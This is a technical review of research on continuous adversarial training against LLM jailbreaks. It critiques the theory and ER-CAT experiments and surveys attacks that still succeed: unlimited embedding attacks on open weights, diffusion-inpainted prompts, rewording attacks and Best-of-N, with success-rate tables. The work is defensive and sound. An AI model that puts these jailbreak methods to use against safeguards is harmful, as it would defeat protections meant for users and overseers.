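The length of Bx_q, which determines how far an input shift of a given size can move the prediction, falls by 71%. The clean risk rises but is still less than a tenth of 0.55, the risk of always answering 0. The model loses most of a weak signal that was easy to attack and keeps most of a strong one, the same kind of tradeoff as in Kumano's robust classifier.

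This is the best case for the theory. The training did not perturb the inputs or use any information about which ones an attacker would shift, yet the model became much less sensitive to changes in them. This advantage follows from Theorem 1 and does not depend on any bound on the robust risk.

### Theorem 2 and its limit on the robust risk

For an embedding with no more coordinates than the input (d ≤ d₀), Theorem 2 states that the trained model's robust risk satisfies

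$$R\le O\!\left(\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The O notation hides factors that depend on the distribution of the inputs. The numerator grows with the strength of the test attack, through M and ρ. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so increasing it lowers the first term.

Fu and Wang think this explains why CAT works. The attack on the left-hand side shifts inputs, while ε limits shifts of embeddings, so training against shifted embeddings lowers the limit on the risk from shifted inputs. They also conclude that the singular values of W should be neither too large, which would raise the numerator, nor too small, which would lower the denominator. ER-CAT's penalty on the embedding matrix comes from this conclusion.

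The proof shows what the limit measures. Let ŷ be the prediction on the clean prompt, y_q the right answer and Δ the largest change that the attacker can cause. Because the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, the robust risk is at most

$$\mathbb E[\hat y^2]-2\,\mathbb E[\hat y\,y_q]+\mathbb E[y_q^2]+\mathbb E[\Delta^2]$$

Fu and Wang bound the first and last terms by multiples of the fraction in the theorem. The second term is never positive, so they drop it. The third equals tr(Λ), which becomes the O(1) term.

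### The attack term grows with the square of the suffix length

The published bound on E[Δ²] is too small. Shifting input i by δᵢ changes the prediction by yᵢδᵢ·(Bx_q)/N. The attacker does best by pointing every shift along Bx_q or directly against it, depending on the sign of the label. All M changes then push the prediction the same way, and the total is

$$\Delta=\frac{\rho}{N}\,\|Bx_q\|\sum_{i}|y_i|$$

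where the sum runs over the M altered examples. Its square grows roughly as M², but the theorem has M.

The appendix drops the extra factor when it applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the square of the combined effect by the sum of the squared labels times the sum of the squared effects of the shifts. Each sum has M terms, so the product contains M², but the proof keeps only the M from the labels. The derivation of the surrogate loss includes both factors in the same step. The earlier theorem by Fu and colleagues also has an attack term that grows with the square of the test suffix's length.

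In the four-dimensional example, the true value of E[Δ²] is 1 + 0.64(M − 1) times the published allowance, which is 6.7 times for ten altered examples and about 26 times for 40.

The O notation cannot absorb an error that grows with M. Suppose the attacker shifts all N inputs by up to √N each. The factor 1 + Mρ²/N² is then equal to 2 for every prompt length, while the true damage grows in proportion to N. Replacing M by M² repairs this part of the theorem:

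$$1+\frac{M^2\rho^2}{N^2}$$

The factor multiplies the same fraction as before, so the way the limit depends on ε does not change.

### A limit that rewards small predictions

The dropped term, −2E[ŷy_q], is the only one that rewards accuracy, because it is large and negative when predictions agree with the right answers. Without it, the limit consists of tr(Λ) and two terms that shrink as the predictions shrink, so the model that minimises the limit ignores the examples and always answers 0.

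For a model that has learned nothing, the theorem's upper bound on the risk is tr(Λ), while the true risk is half that, with or without an attack. The bound is at least tr(Λ) for every model, so the theorem can't show that a trained model does better than this one.

The four-dimensional example shows how much the limit and the risk can differ. The attack columns in the table approximate the true robust risk for different numbers of altered inputs and different radii.

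| Training | c | No attack | 10 inputs, ρ = 1 | 40 inputs, ρ = 0.5 | 40 inputs, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 0.889 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 19 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| ε = 1 | 0.195 | 1.31 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Always answering 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A larger ε makes the model worse against the attack on ten inputs, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the protection. But the proof's bound for the same attack, with M² in place of M, falls from 8.3 to 5.2 and then to 4.2 as ε increases.

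Against the attack on all 40 inputs with ρ = 0.5, training with ε = 0.5 lowers the risk from 2.0 to 1.6. This robustness is useful because the model also does better than one that always answers 0. Increasing ε further loses some of this gain. When ρ = 2, a larger ε greatly lowers the risk, but every trained model does worse than one that always answers 0.

Whether a given ε helps therefore depends on how strong the test attack is. The theorem doesn't capture this dependence, because its limit falls as ε grows in all three cases. It also can't identify the best radius, even though the trade-off between robustness and usefulness is the main practical difficulty with CAT.

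### The singular values in the bound

The limit's dependence on the singular values is also misleading. When ε is zero, every invertible W gives the same predictor and therefore the same risk. Yet the fraction in Theorem 2, without the attack factor, is 4 if all four singular values are 1 and 10,003 if one of them is raised to 10.

When training includes an attack, the fraction can fall while the terms it is supposed to bound rise. For example, let ε be 0.5, and let W have three singular values of 1 and one of 0.5. The multiplier in the direction of the smallest singular value is 0.195. Raising that singular value to 1 increases the multiplier to 0.471, so the prediction responds more strongly to shifts in that direction. The two bounded terms, E[ŷ²] and E[Δ²], both rise by 26%, while the fraction falls from 24.5 to 3.8.

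The discrepancy arises because the proof treats the singular values separately in the numerator and the denominator. In the exact formula for this example, each direction has its own multiplier,

$$c_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{1.125\,\sigma_i^2+4\varepsilon^2}$$

and the same σᵢ appears above and below the line. A large singular value can't raise the multiplier beyond 0.889, and a small one pushes it towards zero. The proof combines the sum of all the σᵢ⁴ with the smallest σᵢ, a combination that occurs in no single direction.

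Very small singular values can still hurt accuracy. In the example, raising the weak singular value lowers the clean risk from 0.79 to 0.62, because the model recovers a signal it had almost lost. Fu and Wang's argument from the theorem, however, is about robustness.

### Training the embedding matrix

Theorem 1 describes the optimal model as a whole, including W. Its proof, however, finds the best attention weights for a given W. After completing the square, the proof is left with a term that contains W, and it treats this term as a constant. The printed term also has the wrong coefficient and power. The correct one is

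$$-2\,\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)I\right)^{-1}W\Lambda^3W^\top\right]$$

It would be harmless if W were frozen. But W is trainable in the model, and changing it lowers the loss further.

One dimension is enough to see the problem. With Λ = 1 and an embedding that multiplies the input by a number w (here the embedding weight, not the hidden task vector), the surrogate loss under the best attention weights is

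$$2-\frac{2w^2}{w^2\left(1+2/N\right)+\varepsilon^2}$$

For any positive ε, this keeps falling as |w| grows. With N = 40 and ε = 0.5, it behaves like this:

| Embedding weight | Surrogate loss | Multiplier c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.950 |
| Limit for very large weights | 0.095 | 0.952 |

The loss never reaches its lower limit, so there is no optimal W for Theorem 1 to describe. The last column matters more for explaining CAT. Without an attack, c is 0.952 for every embedding weight. As the embedding grows, c returns to that value, and the protection against shifted inputs disappears. The embeddings become long compared with ε, which makes the training attack ineffective but doesn't hinder an attacker who shifts the inputs, because W stretches those shifts too.

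Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent this, and *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) contains a similar warning. Freezing W or fixing its scale would also prevent it in the linear model.

The error also affects how to read Theorem 2. The singular values in the limit belong to the trained matrix, which depends on ε. The limit falls as ε grows only if the singular values stay fixed, and the theorem doesn't show that they do. If W grows in proportion to ε, the fraction stays the same.

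Another gap appears even when W is frozen. Theorem 2 allows an embedding with fewer coordinates than the input, the case that resembles a language model. In that case, Theorem 1's equation for the attention weights may have no solution. For example, let W be the single row (1, 1) and let the two inputs have variances 1 and 0.25. The attention layer can only produce a matrix B with two equal columns, because it receives only the sum of the two inputs. Theorem 1's formula requires the second column to be a quarter of the first. The formula holds if W is square and invertible, or if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

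Theorem 1 therefore holds for a frozen, invertible embedding matrix, which covers the two worked examples. For such a matrix, a positive ε shrinks the response to the context, most strongly in the directions with little variance or little stretch. The stronger statement, about a matrix learned during the attack, needs a constraint that the paper doesn't impose.

### The case for applying the theorem to chat models

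Fu and Wang give three reasons for thinking that their model resembles a chat model trained with CAT. One is the earlier argument that linear attention behaves like ordinary attention. Another is that the embedding steps are almost identical, since looking up a token amounts to multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix.

Fu and Wang also point out that both procedures train a model to withstand shifts to its embeddings, although they acknowledge that the two attackers have different aims.

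They rely on Fu and colleagues' earlier comparison with jailbreak suffixes for the last step of the argument, which connects robustness in regression to robustness against jailbreaks.

The two embedding steps use the same multiplication, but their inputs differ. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, which fill the space around the origin. A language model's inputs are one-hot vectors, which are isolated points with no permitted inputs between them.

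Replacing one token with another changes a 1 to a 0 in one position of the one-hot vector and a 0 to a 1 in another, so the input moves by √2, or about 1.41, which is more than the vector's own length of 1. The theorem places no limit on ρ, so one could set it to √2 and the ball around each input would contain every possible swap, but this would allow a very powerful attacker. In the four-dimensional example, where inputs have a typical length of 2, a move that is equally large relative to the input's length corresponds to ρ of about 2.8. Even at ρ = 2, with all 40 inputs under attack, every trained model in the table did worse than one that always answers 0.

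Replacing a token with an unrelated one moves its embedding about 28 times as far as CAT's usual radius allows during training. According to the 2017 paper on part-of-speech tagging, a perturbation as long as the embedding itself could change the meaning of a sentence. Jailbreaks routinely make changes of that size.

The theorem can connect such different distances only because the model is linear in the shifts. Once training has fixed q, doubling a shift doubles its effect on the prediction. If training on small shifts halves the model's response to them, it also halves the response to a shift 28 times as long in the same direction. A chat model has dozens of nonlinear layers, so its behaviour close to a prompt's embeddings may be a poor guide to its behaviour 28 radii away. A theory of CAT most needs to explain why the effect of training on small shifts carries over to token swaps, and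 here that follows from the choice of model.

The linear model also lacks CAT's other puzzling feature, that the vectors used in training match no text. According to *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019), the perturbed embeddings in earlier work on classifiers typically matched no word either, which made it hard to explain why they acted as a regulariser. In the linear model, every perturbed embedding has a matching input. If the embedding has no more coordinates than the input and σ_min is positive, shifting the input by at most ε/σ_min can produce any embedding shift of length ε.

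When W = sI, moving an input by ρ moves its embedding by sρ, so an attack on the input and an attack on the embedding differ only in scale. Training against one unsurprisingly helps against the other. In a language model, however, a user can't produce the shifted embedding with any text, and the open question is why training on it helps with the embeddings that text does produce.

The size of the predicted effect doesn't transfer to real models either. Suppose all input directions have equal variance, the prompt is very long, and ε is 5% of the typical embedding length. The formula for c then becomes

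$$c\approx\frac{1}{1+(0.05\,d)^2}$$

This training reduces the model's response to the context by about 4% with four dimensions, and by a factor of about 42,000 with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Mistral 7B's embeddings. A chat model that responded that much less to its prompt could not hold a conversation. Real embeddings don't vary equally in all directions, so the true effect would be smaller, but it can't be calculated from the linear model.

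To test the assumption on which the argument depends, researchers could move a token's embedding in a straight line towards another token's and measure the probability of a harmful answer at each point, before and after CAT. If the theory captures the mechanism, training should weaken the response by a similar factor along the whole line. If the response weakens only within the training radius and returns beyond it, then CAT's protection against real text must come from something that is not in the linear model.

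## Embedding regularisation and what its tests show

Fu and Wang used their theorem to design a training method, embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training (ER-CAT). It adds a penalty to CAT that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more alike. In tests on six chat models, ER-CAT did clearly better than CAT on Llama 2 and clearly worse on Llama 3.1. The tests can't show whether the penalty caused the improvements, because ER-CAT also puts less weight on the adversarial losses than CAT does.

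### How the penalty works

Because the theorem's bound rises when singular values are very large or very small, Fu and Wang penalise those that are far from the average:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+L_{\text{utility}}(\theta)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\right)^2$$

Here L_adv is the sum of CAT's toward and away losses, σᵢ are the d singular values of the embedding matrix W, and σ̄ is their mean. α weights L_adv, and β weights the penalty. Fu and Wang call the penalty a variance, but they don't divide it by d. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, β = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a weight of 2,048 on the true variance.

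Training needs the gradient of this penalty at every update. Fu and Wang leave the calculation to PyTorch's built-in functions, which give

$$\nabla_W\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2=2\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)\,u_iv_i^\top$$

W maps the unit vector vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is also a unit vector and σᵢ is the factor by which W stretches vᵢ. A small gradient step lowers the singular values above the mean and raises those below it. The mean stays the same because the deviations from it add up to zero.

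Suppose the singular values are 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3, so the squared deviations are 4, 1 and 9, and with β = 0.5 the penalty adds 7 to the loss. One step of ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes the singular values to 1.2, 2.1 and 5.7 and lowers the penalty to 5.67.

The table shows what such a change would do in the linear model. It assumes three independent inputs with variance 1, a prompt of 40 examples and training with ε = 1. The third column is the fraction in the theorem's bound, without the factor for the test attack. The fourth is the typical length of the vector that determines how far a shifted input can move the prediction.

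| Singular values | Sum of squared deviations | Fraction in the bound | Sensitivity to input shifts | Risk without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 14 | 657 | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| 1.2, 2.1, 5.7 | 11.3 | 350 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 2.96 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.46 | 0.14 |

Making the singular values equal reduces the fraction more than 200-fold but makes the model 17% more sensitive to shifted inputs. In this example, the penalty improves accuracy without an attack but doesn't make the model less sensitive to attacks, although Fu and Wang introduced it to improve robustness.

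The last row shows another limitation. The penalty is zero whenever the singular values are equal, however large they are, so it doesn't stop the embeddings from outgrowing ε.

### Six models and six attacks

Fu and Wang trained six chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with CAT and with ER-CAT. Both methods used 60 updates, a radius of 0.05 and the relaxed loss cut-offs. Each update used 8 harmful prompts and 56 harmless ones. The trained LoRA additions had rank 1,024 for the embedding matrix and 64 for the query and key matrices.

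Four of the six attacks add a 20-token suffix to the request:

- GCG and BEAST work as in the earlier experiments on suffix length.
- GCQ uses a second model to choose which suffixes to try on the target.
- Zhu's AutoDAN uses gradients to write a readable suffix, and is a different method from the genetic algorithm of the same name in the 2024 tests.

The other two attacks change the whole prompt. DeepInception puts the request into a hand-written role-play scenario, and PAIR rewords it, with ten rounds allowed for refinement.

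Each attack success rate is a share of 500 answers, from 100 harmful requests with five answers to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt are likely to be similar, so the rates are less precise than rates from 500 independent tests.

### CAT and ER-CAT compared

Each cell gives the CAT result first and the ER-CAT result second. The last column is the unweighted average of the six reported attack success rates.

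| Model | Win rate | GCG | PAIR | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 36.66% / 65.13% | 12.6% / 16.4% | 7.8% / 16.0% | 7.6% / 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.76% / 29.09% | 7.4% / 7.6% | 12.2% / 16.2% | 4.9% / 5.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 67.51% / 65.76% | 23.6% / 15.6% | 13.4% / 4.6% | 12.4% / 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.71% / 29.74% | 3.4% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 3.8% | 2.1% / 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.07% / 74.06% | 20.6% / 16.8% | 15.2% / 13.6% | 12.5% / 9.0% |
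| Gemma 2B | 41.75% / 40.37% | 18.0% / 16.0% | 4.4% / 3.6% | 6.1% / 6.3% |

Vicuna's win rate rose by 28 points, by far the largest gain in usefulness, but all six attacks succeeded more often. PAIR's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, counting an attack as successful if any of the five answers to a prompt was harmful. Vicuna was still much harder to jailbreak than before any adversarial training, when PAIR succeeded 64.4% of the time.

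Mistral's win rate nearly doubled, though the model still lost to the reference model about seven times out of ten. PAIR's success rate rose by 4 points, and the success rates of the other attacks changed by less than 2 points.

The Llama 2 results are the best evidence for ER-CAT. Every attack became less successful, and the win rate fell by less than 2 points. However, CAT had worked unusually badly on this model. It reduced BEAST's success rate only from 18.2% to 17.2%, and GCQ succeeded more often after CAT (8.0%) than before it (5.6%). Xhonneux and colleagues had lowered GCG's success rate on the same model to 5% with CAT, though they used different training settings and tested 40 requests. ER-CAT may therefore have corrected a weakness in this set-up that a better-tuned CAT would not have.

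On Qwen, GCQ's success rate fell from 17.8% to 6.6%, and GCG, BEAST and PAIR also succeeded less often. The win rate fell by 3 points. On Gemma, GCG succeeded slightly less often against ER-CAT and GCQ succeeded more often, so the overall difference was small.

ER-CAT lowered Llama 3.1's win rate by 16 points with no general gain in robustness, and BEAST's success rate rose from 4.4% to 9.0%. Fu and Wang don't mention this drop in usefulness when they discuss the trade-off.

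In *Understanding and Improving Continuous LLM Adversarial Training via In-context Learning Theory*, ER-CAT achieved a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1, although the abstract presents the experiments as showing an improvement. Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen each improved on one measure and got worse on the other, so their results can't show whether ER-CAT improved the trade-off or only gained on one measure by losing on the other. The average win rate rose by 3.3 points across the six models, but fell by 1.8 points when Vicuna is excluded.

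ER-CAT took between 9% (Vicuna) and 36% (Gemma) longer to train than the same method without the penalty, and the increase was less than three and a half minutes for every model. These timings are rough. The penalty added 87 seconds for Vicuna and 166 for Llama 2, although Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2 with matrices of the same size.

### The lower weight on the adversarial losses

Fu and Wang set α to 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT, so the losses on attacked prompts count a fifth as much in ER-CAT as in CAT, relative to the harmless conversations. This change alone could make a model more useful and easier to jailbreak, which is what happened to Vicuna and, to a lesser extent, Mistral. Fu and Wang did not report a CAT run with α = 0.1, so the effect of the lower α can't be separated from the effect of the penalty.

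The lower weight doesn't explain all the results, because it should not have made Llama 2 and Qwen more robust or reduced Llama 3.1's win rate. But Fu and Wang report only one trained model per setting, so some of these differences could come from random variation in training.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* isolates the effect of its method better, because it adds WARDEN's weighting of difficult examples to CAT without changing the attack, the optimiser, the utility weight or the length of training. It mentions ER-CAT's penalty but compares WARDEN only with CAT, CAPO and MixAT.

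### The penalty's coefficient

Fu and Wang also varied β with α fixed at 0.1, and tested the models with GCG and BEAST:

| β | Vicuna: win rate | GCG | BEAST | Qwen: win rate | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.04% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 74.60% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.4 | 57.19% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 74.52% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.13% | 16.4% | 16.2% | 74.06% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.6 | 70.30% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 65.93% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
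| 0.8 | 68.26% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 68.67% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| 1.0 | 59.73% | 16.2% | 14.4% | 72.15% | 18.8% | 18.0% |

For Qwen at β = 0.5, this table gives BEAST a success rate of 10.4%, while the main results give 15.4% for the same setting. One of these figures is probably a typo.

Increasing β fivefold has no consistent effect. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate rises from 16.4% at β = 0.5 to 30.0% at β = 0.6, then falls to 17.0% at β = 0.8. This looks more like random variation between training runs than an effect of β. If so, random variation could also explain the 8-point improvement against GCG on Llama 2, though that model did better against all six attacks.

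Among the Vicuna runs, the more useful a model was, as measured by win rate, the more often GCG jailbroke it, whatever its β. Ranking the runs by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by GCG's success rate, which would happen by chance only once in 720 times.

CAT doesn't fit this pattern. It left Vicuna with a win rate of 36.66% and a GCG success rate of 12.6%, whereas ER-CAT with β = 0.4 gave 57.19% and 12.0%. BEAST also succeeded less often against this ER-CAT model, at 12.4% versus 14.4%. ER-CAT therefore seems to have improved Vicuna's trade-off between win rate and robustness to suffix attacks, but the cause could be the penalty or the lower α. The runs don't include PAIR, the attack against which Vicuna lost the most robustness.

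All six Qwen runs were more robust than CAT to both attacks and had lower win rates. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, and a lower α should have the opposite effect. The Qwen results are therefore some evidence that the penalty itself changes the model, but not that it improves the trade-off.

Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser, AdamW, hides the effect of β. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant hardly changes the training. But β multiplies only the penalty, so changing it can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose CAT's losses give an embedding parameter a gradient of −1 and the penalty, before multiplication by β, gives it 10. The total is 1 with β = 0.2 and 9 with β = 1, and AdamW turns both into steps of about the same size. If the penalty's gradient were only 2, the totals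 would be −0.6 and 1, and the two values of β would move the parameter in opposite directions.

The explanation therefore holds only if, even at β = 0.2, the penalty usually outweighs CAT's losses in the embedding layer or changes the embeddings in the same direction. If the penalty outweighs those losses, ER-CAT may help by preventing them from changing the embeddings much, and any other strong penalty on that layer might help equally. Xhonneux and colleagues did not train the embedding layer and reported a milder loss of usefulness on Mistral.

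### What happened to the singular values

Fu and Wang tracked the singular values of the embedding matrix during training. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT lowered the largest singular value, raised the smallest and reduced the standard deviation, while the mean changed by less than 2% on every model. So the penalty has the intended effect on the matrix. But Fu and Wang acknowledge that the reduction in the standard deviation may be too small, so it is a less convincing explanation for a 28-point change in Vicuna's win rate.

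The low-rank update limits how much the penalty can reduce the spread of the singular values. Four of the models have 4,096-dimensional embeddings, and a rank-1,024 update can't make all 4,096 singular values equal unless the middle 2,048 are already equal. Training all the embedding weights would remove this limit and show whether reducing the spread further improves robustness further.

### Varying the perturbation radius

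The theorem is about the effect of the radius ε, so the most direct test is to train models with different values of ε. Fu and Wang did this for Vicuna and Qwen with seven values between 0 and 0.1. On Vicuna, ER-CAT and CAT remained about equally robust as ε increased, but CAT's win rate fell rapidly. On Qwen, CAT's results changed a great deal with ε, more than ER-CAT's did. When ε was above 0.02, ER-CAT was more robust than CAT in most of the Qwen tests.

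The fall in Vicuna's win rate under CAT fits the exact solution of the linear model, in which a larger radius weakens the response to the prompt and makes predictions less accurate. ER-CAT's lower sensitivity to the radius ε might come from the penalty, but a lower α would have a similar effect. The radius affects training only through the adversarial losses, so giving these losses a fifth of the weight should make the radius matter less.

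The runs with ε = 0 are especially useful for testing the theory. They involve no attack, so CAT becomes ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, harmful answers and harmless conversations. The theorem's bound for a given embedding matrix is highest at this radius, and the model should be least robust. Xhonneux and colleagues found that fine-tuning without an attack gave Gemma and Phi-3-mini essentially no protection against GCG, though they used different losses.

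The theory also predicts that the penalty alone should give ER-CAT no advantage over CAT at ε = 0, because without an attack the singular values of an invertible embedding matrix don't affect the linear model's predictions. If ER-CAT already outperforms CAT at ε = 0, the cause must be the lower α or some effect of the penalty that the linear model lacks. An advantage that appears only as ε grows would be easier to reconcile with the theory. Fu and Wang plot the runs at ε = 0 but don't discuss this comparison.

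### A control experiment

The simplest way to separate the effects of the penalty and the lower adversarial weight is to train each model with all four combinations of α = 0.5 or 0.1 and β = 0 or 0.5. The existing CAT and ER-CAT runs are two of these. The most important missing run is CAT with α = 0.1 and no penalty. If it raises Vicuna's win rate to about 65% with similar attack success rates, the penalty is unnecessary for Vicuna. If the win rate stays near 37%, the penalty must be responsible for the improvement, alone or in combination with the lower α.

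Each combination would need several random seeds, given how much the results varied with β. It would also need the full set of attacks, because GCG and BEAST alone would miss most of Vicuna's increased vulnerability to PAIR. Training with several values of α, with and without the penalty, would allow a comparison of win rates at equal attack success rates.

A clear benefit from the penalty would not be enough to confirm the theory's account of singular values. Confirming it would require comparing ER-CAT with two other versions of CAT that use the same α. One would freeze the embedding matrix, and the other would penalise departures from its original values without making its singular values more equal. If either matched ER-CAT, the benefit would probably come from the embeddings changing less during training. The theory would gain support only if ER-CAT did better than both and its advantage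 grew as the singular values became more equal.

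## Attacks that still succeed

The tests of ER-CAT, like most tests of CAT, used one text prompt at a time. Real attackers can also change the embeddings without any limit, put the request in unfamiliar words, spread it over a conversation, try thousands of times or retrain the model. CAT fails against some of these attacks and does surprisingly well against others, which gives some idea of what the training changes in a model. For several of these attacks, the only evidence comes from latent adversarial training (LAT) or from defences that aren't adversarial training, so it applies to CAT only indirectly.

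### Embedding attacks without a limit

CAT models resist embedding attacks within the radius ε better than the original models do. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed that limit, the attack broke every model they tested, pushing the loss on the harmful answers below the level at which the models began to comply with every harmful request in the test.

The researchers ran the unlimited attack to check that training had not merely hidden the gradients from the attacker's search. With no limit, an attack can turn the prompt into almost any sequence of vectors, and some sequence will make practically any answer likely, so hidden gradients would have been the likely reason for a failure. The attack succeeded, which shows that the gradients were not completely hidden, but it doesn't prove that ten steps find the most harmful shift within the radius. Restarting the search from many random points,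 as Mądry and colleagues did for images, would test that more directly.

How much this failure matters depends on who has the weights. A user of a hosted chat model can only send text, which the provider's software converts to embeddings. Anyone who downloads an open model can feed in their own vectors instead, and CAT gives little protection against this. Often they wouldn't even need an attack, because the original model, without CAT, is also available for download.

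Hu and colleagues removed the limit from training as well, by setting the radius to ten million. In effect, only the number of search steps (20 or 40) then restricts the attack. This might make a model more robust to large shifts, but they tested it only against text attacks, and an attacker with the weights can always run more steps than were used in training.

A weak embedding attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Circuit breakers train a model to turn its internal representations of harmful content away from their original direction. They are not adversarial training, but their creators tested them with embedding attacks. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack from the original evaluation and reached a 100% success rate on both released models.

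### Harmful requests in other words

The politely reworded requests in PoliteHarmBench succeeded at most 15% of the time against CAT and 12.5% of the time against R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues don't report how often the plain versions succeeded without an attack, so it is unclear how many of these successes were due to the politeness. They left developing better training data to later work.

Hu and colleagues took up the problem in 2026. They point out that models which resist elaborate optimised attacks can still give in when someone translates a request into a less common language or puts it in the past tense. Their diagnosis starts from a distinction between two risks:

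$$R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\,\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta),\qquad R_{\text{emp}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta}L(x_i+\delta)$$

Here q is the distribution of all natural prompts that could lead to a harmful answer, and x₁, …, xₙ are the prompts in the training set. CAT addresses the maximum, which is taken over a small neighbourhood around each training prompt, but not the gap between these n prompts and the whole of q. For example, a past-tense version of a request can lie far outside every neighbourhood.

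Hu and colleagues' remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates new prompts with a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which can only continue a text, a diffusion model can fill in any missing part. The researchers give it a harmful answer and have it fill in the prompt, which is called inpainting. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training data, they generate 1,000 prompts, score the target model's answers, and keep the 16 most effective prompts. They then run CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

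The results cover 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. Best-of-N sends 1,000 randomly garbled copies of each request, while the repeated-request attack sends the original wording 1,000 times. The inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | Any attack |
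|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| | LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| | Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
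| | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

The inpainting results show a serious weakness in CAT. The prompts are not tuned to the CAT model's gradients, and many work on several models, yet they succeed against CAT nearly as often as against the original Llama. This version of CAT used no radius or cut-offs in training and added a KL term for harmless prompts, but these changes didn't fix the weakness.

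DAT's improvement is harder to judge because DAT trains on the same kind of prompt that the inpainting attack uses. The other four attacks give a fairer comparison. On Llama, their separate success rates add up to 17% for CAT and 18% for DAT, so together they succeeded on at most that share of requests, and DAT has no clear advantage. On Qwen, they succeeded on at least 14% of requests with CAT and at most 8% with DAT, so there the benefit extends to other attacks. Hu and colleagues did not test translated or past-tense requests, although they use these examples to introduce the problem.

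The Llama version of DAT was also trained with half CAT's learning rate and batch size, and nearly twice the weight on harmless prompts. These differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 32%, but they could affect the small gaps in the other columns.

The ablations suggest that a model needs both varied prompts and perturbations. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on the diffusion prompts without perturbing them, inpainting succeeded 23% of the time but Best-of-N succeeded 88%. In a separate series, raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. The effectiveness of the prompts also mattered, since the rate was 61% with the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, higher than with a single effective one.

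Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss always lies between −M and M, the risk on natural prompts and the risk on the diffusion model's prompts differ by at most 2Mν. Here ν measures how far apart the two distributions of prompts are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two numbers between −M and M cannot differ by more than 2M anyway, so the bound is useful only if ν is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate it. The bound also applies to prompts drawn at random from the diffusion model, while DAT trains on the most effective 1.6% of them, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

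This diagnosis is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, who blame a narrow range of harmful answers in training rather than a narrow range of prompts.

### A retest with rewording attacks

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) compared CAT and LAT on two models, using attacks from HarmBench. PAIR and TAP are attacks that reword the request. The GSM8K figures in the table are the share of school mathematics problems solved correctly.

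| Model | Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 17% | 27% | 25% | 26% | 75.4% |
| | CAT | 1% | 1% | 26% | 19% | 67.7% |
| | LAT | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 45.8% |
| | Personality training | 5% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 3% | 40% | 15% | 21% | 24.4% |
| | CAT | 9% | 16% | 37% | 34% | 22.4% |
| | LAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7.7% |
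| | Personality training | 3% | 34% | 11% | 20% | 24.3% |

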